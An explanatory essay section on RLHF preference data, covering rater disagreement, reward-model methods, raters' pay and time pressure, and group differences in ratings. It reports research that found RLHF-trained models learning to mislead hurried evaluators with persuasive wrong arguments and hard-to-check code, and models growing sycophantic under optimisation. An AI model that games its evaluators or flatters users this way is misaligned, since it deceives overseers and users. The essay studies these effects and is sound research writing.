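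In an average of log-odds, a few comparisons with strong preferences can outweigh many with mild ones. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 60% of raters favour the agreeable answer, and in the tenth only 1% do. The nine contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is negative and weak optimisation would make the model less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues then added a user's wrong belief to general-knowledge questions and generated 64 agreeable and 64 corrective answers to each. Public reward models scored the agreeable answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the team kept only the highest-scoring of several generated answers, choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whatever bias the reward has. It is weaker evidence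 that raters caused the bias, because the experiment measured reward models and not the raters whose choices had trained them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to changes in the raters' own state.

### Technical replies and what they need

The least demanding approach works with ordinary anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional reward models give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores.

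They tested these models on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers themselves could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure indicates that something was missing, but doesn't identify what it was.

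The team also used the ranges to score answers cautiously, by the low end of what a rater might think. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious version of the evenly spaced model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. In the college example, though, a rule that avoids divisive answers might well remove the paragraph on financial aid. A developer can see from the range that people disagree, but not who they are or whose view should prevail.

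Response times could supply some of the missing information about how strongly raters feel. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a standard model from psychology in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, so stronger preferences lead to quicker choices. They prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference of anonymous raters, even if each rater makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide, so a rater who hurries through a queue would appear to have strong preferences.

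In a test on 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later, the method scored about 0.998 for matching the direction of the group's average preference, where 1 is a perfect match. Using choices alone scored 0.993–0.994. The gain is small, and the task is quite unlike rating chatbot answers. Even a perfect measure of how strongly a rater feels may not reflect what a user stands to lose.

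If a developer can link several choices to the same person, it can adapt the reward to that person. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to compress a few of a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers. The reward model also takes these numbers as input, so the same answer can score differently for different people. The model that writes the answers can use the numbers too.

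In one test, one simulated user judged answers by helpfulness and another by honesty, and the team kept only the pairs of answers on which they disagreed. A standard reward model predicted their choices correctly about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the personalised one was right 75% of the time. With four simulated users, the figures were 53% and 61%. The personalised model still beat the standard one when a quarter of the answers it had about a user were wrong. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also infers a user's tastes from a few comparisons.

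Personalisation would help the low-income student if the training data included people like her and she was willing to answer a few questions first. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey of two to eight questions. They simulated their users because no large, realistic dataset of diverse people's preferences existed.

Sometimes a developer wants one model for everybody, for instance because it can't tell users apart. Shirali and colleagues study what DPO-style training would need to reach one target, the highest average reward across types of user. Anonymous comparisons aren't enough, however many there are. Pairs of comparisons from the same person allow an approximate correction, because they show how much people's preferences vary. To reach the target exactly, the team collects a choice from every type of user on every pair of answers, then trains only on the pairs where all types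 agree.

The college example shows why we can learn about disagreement using only the cases where raters agree. One affluent and one low-income rater both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. When they agree, the odds on B are almost 13 to 1. The logarithm of those odds is 2.54. Apart from rounding, this is the sum of the two groups' reward gaps (2.94 in favour of B and 0.41 in favour of A), so halving it gives their average.

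But the pair disagrees 59% of the time, and the method discards all those choices. Shirali and colleagues proved that with four or more types, no training objective of this kind can use the disagreements and still be consistent, meaning certain to reach the right answer as data accumulates. Developers can avoid this tradeoff by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but that costs more and requires knowing who belongs to which type. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different response lengths, the consistent method raised the trained model's agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%.

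Ferrara and colleagues' bias-adjusted DPO deals with errors that raters share. The developer specifies an attribute that shouldn't count, such as a name or the length of an answer. Training then estimates how much raters favour it, either as a group or individually. The model learns less from a win when the winning answer has the favoured attribute, because the method treats part of that win as bias, and more when an answer wins despite lacking it.

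In the experiment with signatures, which also planted a bias about names associated with race, the method removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused. With 227 real raters who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the extra length. But it can't correct a bias that nobody has declared. Developers also can't tell from votes how much of a shared preference is bias, because the choices look identical whether every rater is biased towards long answers or long answers really are better. By default, the method keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model, and a developer who wants a different rate has to specify it.

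### People who were never asked

All of these methods rearrange or reinterpret the raters' preferences. If the college company knew which raters had low incomes, it could count each of their choices nine times. The two groups would then count equally, and the pooled preference for A would fall to 32.5%, matching the users. However, the quirks of those few raters would also count nine times.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a developer who can reweight raters individually can reach any mixture of their preferences. However, for each pair of answers, the strength of preference the model learns must lie between the lowest and highest among the raters. If every rater is affluent and leans towards A, no set of weights will produce a model that leans towards B.

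If no low-income people rate responses, no statistical method can recover their preferences from the other raters' choices alone. Low-income students might badly want to hear about grants, or they might not care. The affluent raters would make the same choices either way, so any method that relies only on those choices would produce the same model. The company could ask its affluent raters to judge what a poorer student would want, but those judgments would be guesses, and the company would need to ask some poorer students to check them.

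## What do time limits, low pay and insecure work do to the ratings?

A rater who matched the users in age, income and outlook could still pick the wrong answer because he had only five minutes to read it, or because he had stopped caring. Such conditions make a chatbot worse only if they change how raters judge, the changed judgements shift the pooled ratings, and training carries that shift into the model. There is good evidence that training does this, including the experiment in which a model came to sign mostly with women's names because simulated raters favoured them. Researchers have also measured the kinds of mistake raters make. But the claim that short timers, low pay or fear of dismissal cause those mistakes is mostly inference, because the people who documented these conditions didn't have the ratings, and research on the ratings didn't test the effect of changing the conditions.

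### Pay, timers and dismissals

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, contains some of the most detailed figures on US data workers, who label, check and rate material for AI companies. The union organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them.

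The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The union also had an interest in the results. In the Alphabet Workers Union's press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), its president called on data workers to join its fight for a say over their conditions. Some respondents evaluated search results or wrote content rather than rating chatbot answers. The percentages could therefore be noticeably different for raters in general.

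Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for waiting. Someone with median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.76 for each hour at the desk.

Employers set an "average estimated time" per task for 69% of respondents, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, one of the larger contractors, said that if the company allows five minutes for reviewing a video and the review takes ten, it pays for five. At a rate of $15 an hour, a careful worker who takes twice the allowed time earns $7.50 an hour. A former worker at Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, had five minutes to read an essay-length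 text, grade it and write feedback. On some other projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker got nothing.

A respondent who checked facts for Google through a subcontractor of GlobalLogic also had five minutes per task. As early as 2023, workers assessing answers from Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Five minutes is plenty of time to notice that one answer about a father's dizziness is warmer than the other, but finding out which blood pressure tablets are dangerous to stop suddenly could take the full five minutes.

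More than 60% of respondents said they escalate or skip tasks for lack of time at least occasionally, and 33% said they do so frequently every week. If raters of chatbot answers behave the same way, there will be the least data on long and difficult answers, where careful judgement matters most.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that 46% of respondents said that, several times a week or more, they receive tasks they aren't adequately trained for. The study's claim that 87% "regularly" receive such tasks counts everyone except the 13% who said it never happens. Google once encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to the same study, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who knows nothing about medicine can then still reward a medical answer for its friendly tone.

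Journalists describe similar conditions at GlobalLogic, though they relied heavily on union members too. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that general raters started at $16 an hour and "super raters", who usually had postgraduate degrees, started at $20 or more. Subcontracted staff earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. The company laid off hundreds of people in early 2025. It also expected 97% accuracy from content moderators while discouraging them from asking one another too many questions. InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

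*Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a federal complaint that the union filed in February 2025. The complaint alleged that GlobalLogic had banned talk of wages on its internal forums and fired Ricardo Levario, a team leader who had raised the subject. Google replied that the workers were employees of Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. In September, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic after several had complained about pay differences, according to the news agency AFP.

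Conditions vary widely across the industry. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task, while Outlier advertises $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. Scale AI says it pays at least the local minimum wage. Much of the work described in the Dawn article, though, is labelling images rather than comparing answers. Data workers interviewed for an article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre, often didn't know which company they were working for, or whether a person or an AI system was checking their work.

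These conditions don't prove that the ratings are bad. People on low pay can be conscientious, and many of those in the union's survey said they took pride in their work. But some of these arrangements reward raters for skipping checks. When the payment for a task covers a fixed five minutes, a rater who takes longer to check a fact isn't paid for the extra time.

### Raters who stop judging

Some contractors have used a chatbot to do their judging for them. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three people who worked on OpenAI projects. Two of them said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This person had wanted "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

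Reviewers check for AI use by looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished suspiciously fast. Speed therefore counts as evidence of cheating on these projects, although managers on some others demand it. Reviewers mustn't use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or tell suspects what raised suspicion. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but nobody knows how many went undetected. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

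A fourth contractor had trained models for various AI companies, which Cox does not name. This person either ignored the answers and chose at random or picked the worst one, hoping to sabotage the training. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. Suppose 73% of attentive raters prefer answer A, which gives it a lead of about one point in the reward model. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 70.7% and its lead to 0.88. If one in ten deliberately picks the answer they think is worse, its share falls to 68.4% and its lead to 0.77. Deliberate wrong choices therefore reduce the lead about twice as much as random ones, but the raters making them would have to outnumber honest raters to reverse the order.

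Saboteurs could do more harm on unusual subjects. OpenAI collected only one rating for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so other raters could not outvote a bad choice. The reward model can still learn from comparisons on similar prompts, but if a subject appears in only a few dozen comparisons, one saboteur might have judged many of them.

Raters who secretly use AI could be a bigger problem, because many of them may consult the same few chatbots. Suppose attentive raters are evenly split between a long answer and a short one, and one rater in ten asks a chatbot that always picks the long one. The long answer then gets 55% of the choices and a lead of 0.2. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the long answer by about seven. If the same number of raters had clicked at random instead, the split would have stayed at 50%.

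### Wrong answers that pass a quick check

Hurried raters can also be fooled even when they try hard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They asked people to judge the output from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task.

For the passages, the readers were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw a question with two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

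After RLHF, the share of output that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the output was hardly any more likely to be correct. People also became worse at telling correct output from incorrect output.

| Task and source of the reward | Time allowed | Judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong output approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from people without a time limit | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
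| Passages, ratings from users of Chatbot Arena | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is fair.

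An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The retrained passage model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programs had become harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

The evaluators were making an effort. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent an average of 558 seconds on the retrained model's programs, up from 540. Readers also had a financial reason to be careful, since they earned $3 for a correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one.

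Wen and colleagues gave every reader three minutes, so we can't tell how much the time limit contributed to the missed errors. The questions were answerable with enough time, since the correct answers came from groups of three to five people working without a limit. But those people were answering the questions themselves and didn't have to resist a persuasive argument.

Longer deadlines may not solve the problem. In the table's first row, the ratings used for training came from people who had no time limit and had been told to do their best, yet the resulting model still misled hurried readers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often. So the imperfect reward was an important part of the problem, and hurried raters aren't the only source of imperfect rewards. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might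 give better answers or make its mistakes harder to spot.

Raters' preference for a confident tone may help explain why they miss such errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to score 900 texts from one to five and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors or details that contradicted the request.

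In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models write either authoritatively or cautiously. The three researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their findings with the workers'. Workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. More assertive answers also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68).

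This is bad news for the careful answer about the blood pressure tablet, whose rival sounds much surer of itself.

Carelessness again seems a poor explanation. Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong prompt as an attention check, and workers scored these lower than the answer beside them more than 97% of the time. But the workers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affects raters' other judgments. They think that training raters and paying them to be accurate might help, but they didn't test either.

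They also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model when people rated their answers equally good. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The evidence is weak because the two models differed in many other ways.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Sometimes raters have no preference to report. When people answer a question only because somebody asked it, social scientists call the response a non-attitude. Converse (1964) found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost random answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used in preference training are non-attitudes, and that developers should identify these before deciding how to combine the ratings.

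They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. A constructed preference contains some information but may change with the wording of the question, whereas a genuine preference should stay fairly stable. Ratings can also be wrong because the rater misread the task.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore test for consistency. They check whether a person gives the same item a similar score on another occasion, whether changing the wording or order of presentation affects the score, and whether the person's views on related items fit together. Two raters can pass these tests while measuring different things, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

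Most preference datasets don't allow such tests, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that do. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's judgements of how harmful various prompts are. The team looked for pairs of very similar items that one person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This is compatible with the overall 20% only if the more consistent half of raters supplied most of the pairs.

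In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the same person gave different scores to the same answer to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They thought four were mistakes about the task and one was a genuine but unsettled view. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

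The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, but the researchers had selected those cases for being inconsistent, so the percentage is little evidence of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

PluriHarms compared prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

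The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. This suggests that the inconsistency wasn't just random error, which would tend to average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That would matter to a developer using such verdicts to decide what a model should refuse.

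The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. If the raters were supposed to represent the public, removing the inconsistent ones would also leave a stricter group representing everyone.

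Screening out inconsistent raters wouldn't be easy either. Demographic, political, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were, and the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues plausibly suggest that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they didn't compare raters working under different conditions. The design of some rating tasks probably encourages non-attitudes too. Anthropic's early eight-point scale, for instance, had no option for a tie, so a rater with no preference had to invent one.

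### Could distress change what raters prefer?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without reservation and delay practical advice. If enough raters were under strain, a chatbot trained on their choices might respond to distressed users in the same way. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from preference raters.

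Under the proposed mechanism, strain makes raters more likely to choose the comforting answer. If strain affects 20% of ratings and raises the chance of that choice by 15 percentage points in those ratings, the overall preference for the comforting answer rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points. An even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the comforting answer gains 0.12 points of reward. If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it would give the comforting one about 77% of the time afterward.

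Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift, because the new raters would share the same error. Shared conditions also reduce the information gained from a large workforce. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1. Their ratings provide about as much information as those of 48 independent people. These numbers are illustrative, since no one has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

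The strain of disturbing material could affect ratings if workers move between labelling it and comparing chatbot answers, or if the prompts behind those answers involve abuse or suicide. The best evidence of this strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, including the Kenyan work for OpenAI that *Time* magazine exposed in 2023. Fraizer recounts that the contractors earned less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content. They were labelling material for a toxicity filter, so their case isn't evidence about people who compare answers.

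A developer could test the hypothesis with its own records. If it is right, raters' choices should drift during a session, or as they see more distressing prompts, even after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions. A lack of drift would count against it. Outsiders rarely have these records, but they can test finished models. Strained raters should produce a model that is unusually comforting when people describe grief, loneliness or crisis, and close to normal otherwise. If the model is warmer about everything, ordinary training for friendliness is a better explanation.

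The test on finished models can't establish the cause, because a company might deliberately train its chatbot to be gentle with people in distress, and that would look much the same from outside.

### How to test working conditions directly

Wen, Hosking, Ghafouri and their colleagues studied people's judgements without varying pay, time or job security. A developer could vary these conditions in a randomised experiment, either by sending the same pairs of answers to raters with three minutes and to raters with no limit, or by comparing a fixed payment per task with an hourly wage.

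This experiment wouldn't be especially expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point shift in how often raters pick an answer, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 4,400 independent comparisons in each group. It would need more if each rater judged many pairs, but Anthropic collected about 160,000 comparisons in 2022. The developer could then train a reward model on each group's ratings and optimise a chatbot against each model, to see whether the difference reached users. Some of the pairs should have a known right answer. Otherwise, the experiment might show that slower or better-paid raters choose differently without showing that they choose better.

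## Does it matter which social groups the raters come from?

The college chatbot failed its poorer users because affluent and low-income people disagreed sharply about one paragraph, but the percentages in that example were invented. Researchers have mostly measured much smaller differences between real social groups, and people within each group disagree a great deal. The mix of raters still affects what a model learns, but even a perfectly representative group can only choose among the answers a developer shows them, which tend to be similar.

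### Do groups rate answers differently?

PRISM, which also supplied ratings for the research on non-attitudes, links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, nearly 1,400 of them held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening messages, saw up to four models' answers to each and scored every answer on a slider from 1 to 100. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial.

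Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings varied much more on how important it was for a model to reflect their values, with an average of 54.

Participants' favourite models varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were close enough that chance alone could reorder them. Conversation topics also varied between groups. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more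 than younger people did. A model could therefore rank higher in one group because it was good at that group's topics.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, avoided this problem by giving all raters answers from the same pool of 1,761. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. They then estimated the separate effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country.

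They report these effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that half of the comparison group would agree that an answer has the quality in question.

| Group and comparison group | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group would |
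|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black people, compared with White people | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black people, compared with White people | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
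| People aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues summarise the first row by writing that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. That makes the gap sound bigger than it is, because the 18% is a reduction in odds. In the example, 45 men in 100 would call an answer toxic, compared with 50 women in 100.

The differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The team tested 70 combinations of group and quality, and all seven in the table were significant at about the 1% level. Chance alone would produce roughly one such result. The age result is the hardest to interpret because people over 60 showed no similar effect, though there were only 46 of them. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

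Disagreement within groups was much more striking. On average, about three people rated each answer, and in 85.3% of cases they didn't all give the same rating. That figure counts even a one-point gap on a five-point scale, so it includes many trivial disagreements. A better measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. Across all the groups compared, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Whichever group a developer chose, its members would often disagree.

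### Do models trained on different groups behave differently?

Ali and colleagues then trained models on one group's ratings at a time. They applied DPO to seven open models, all small by 2026 standards, and used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers.

Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 5.0 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants' raised that rate by 4.7 points. Training on women's ratings rather than men's lowered toxicity by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. These effects were specific to the quality people had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

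The direction of the first two results may seem odd, because conservatives and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware. One possible explanation is that training changes a model less when the raters are already satisfied with most answers. Another is that GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness are closer to the judgments of liberal and White participants. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed about 85% of the time, but nobody asked the conservative or Black participants to judge the models trained on their ratings, and they might have liked those models better.

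Decisions about how to process the ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. All the figures below are differences in toxicity on the same 100-point scale.

| Choice made in training | Extra reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.4 points |
| A five-point rating scale instead of a two-point one | 4.4 points |
| Every individual rating instead of a majority vote | 8.4 points |
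| DPO instead of GRPO, another training algorithm | 13.9 points |
| Every individual rating instead of only unanimous ones | 20.3 points |

The rating scale's effect is only one point larger than gender's, which is hardly decisive. Keeping disagreement has a clearer effect, but some of it may come from having more data. Raters were unanimous about only one answer in seven, and keeping every rating leaves about three times as many ratings as taking a majority vote.

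Data volume probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Averaging the raters' scores leaves one label per answer, just as a majority vote does, but it reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, compared with 15.8 for the majority vote and 24.2 for keeping every rating. If two raters consider an answer harmless and a third finds it extremely toxic, the third rating shifts the average but has no effect on the majority vote.

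These experiments are decent evidence that a model can pick up a group's tastes, but weak evidence about how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot. All the prompts concerned gender, where men and women might be especially likely to disagree. One model with its safety training removed wrote all the answers, and it was sometimes given instructions such as to answer as a believer in patriarchy. Only 138 participants were Black, so the models trained on that group's ratings used at most about 690 ratings for each quality.

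### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Another approach is to take finished reward models and measure whose opinions their scores match. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this for seven open reward models from 2023, using questions from Pew opinion surveys of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if they were the shares of a population giving each answer, and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups.

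Suppose a question has two possible replies and the reward model scores the first reply one point higher. The conversion gives 73% to the first reply and 27% to the second. If 60% of a group chose the first reply, the difference is 13 percentage points, and the match is 0.87 out of 1. Elle averaged these matches over all the questions.

The quality of the match depended mainly on the reward model. In a similar test on PRISM, the best reward model scored 0.93 against the participants as a whole and the worst scored 0.73. But the models tended to match the same groups better than others. In the Pew data, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups.

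The reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people earning under $30,000 relatively well and people with strong political ideologies relatively badly. We would not expect this if reward models copied the young graduates who rated answers for InstructGPT.

The method may explain some of it. If a reward model gives every reply a similar score, converting those scores into "opinions" spreads them almost evenly across the replies, which makes the model look closer to groups whose members are evenly divided. We also can't tell from Elle's results who the raters were, because a reward model inherits much from the language model it started as, and at least one of the seven learned partly from GPT-4's judgements. A developer can't assume that a reward model will share the opinions of whoever rated the answers, and has to test it directly.

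Choosing a reward model with a high benchmark score doesn't replace such a test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 24 models' scores on RewardBench with their tendency to avoid stereotypes. RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better answer. Each item in the stereotype test offered two continuations of a short text, one stereotypical and the other the opposite.

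Models with higher benchmark scores were better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). On gender, higher-scoring models tended to do worse (−0.37), but with 24 models that could easily be chance. It is safest to assume that the benchmark doesn't predict gender bias.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that an overall bias score near zero can be misleading. The leading reward models leaned against stereotypes about race and religion and towards stereotypes about gender and occupation. These tendencies cancelled out in the average, but a user asking about nurses or engineers would encounter only one of them.

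### What representative raters can't choose

A developer could recruit raters who match the users in every recorded respect. Kirk and colleagues tested a simple version of this with PRISM's US and UK samples, which roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They let a small group pick its favourite model, treated that model as the choice for everyone, and checked how people had rated it.

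Larger groups of raters usually picked models that people liked better, and an all-male group tended to pick models that were worse for everyone else. But in the US sample, a group of 100 White people picked models that were slightly better for the population as a whole than those picked by a representative group of 100, and worse for people who weren't White. A developer who checked only the average rating would have missed that the minority was worse off.

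No model pleased most people. In the US sample, people chose the most popular model 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, well above the 25% expected by chance. Representative raters can identify the best compromise among the available models, but more than half of users may still be unhappy with it.

The answers offered to raters may also be too alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to each everyday request, such as one for travel recommendations or for help talking to a parent.

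The researchers had selected three of these answers for the values they expressed, with two at opposite ends of one dimension and the third balanced. The fourth was whatever the model Llama 3.3 wrote by default. The researchers concentrated on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had used to explain differences between societies. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational values. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise tolerance, equality and participation.

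People's choices varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. For everyday requests like these, recruiting raters from more countries would therefore add less variety than one might expect.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends of the two dimensions. Only 41% of people had preference scores at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. On at least one dimension, the other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the models did.

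The figure is only a rough guide. It comes from 60 requests that the participants hadn't written, and it relies on GPT-4o's classifications of the models' answers, which were correct 80–91% of the time in a test. The main analysis also left out every case where somebody chose Llama's default answer, which may make people look further from the models than they are. Still, the models' answers were more concentrated at one end than people's choices were.

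This matters for training because developers usually generate candidate answers by asking a model the same thing several times. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious rater can pick the kindest or the clearest, but the developer can't tell from that choice whether the rater would have preferred a religious answer.

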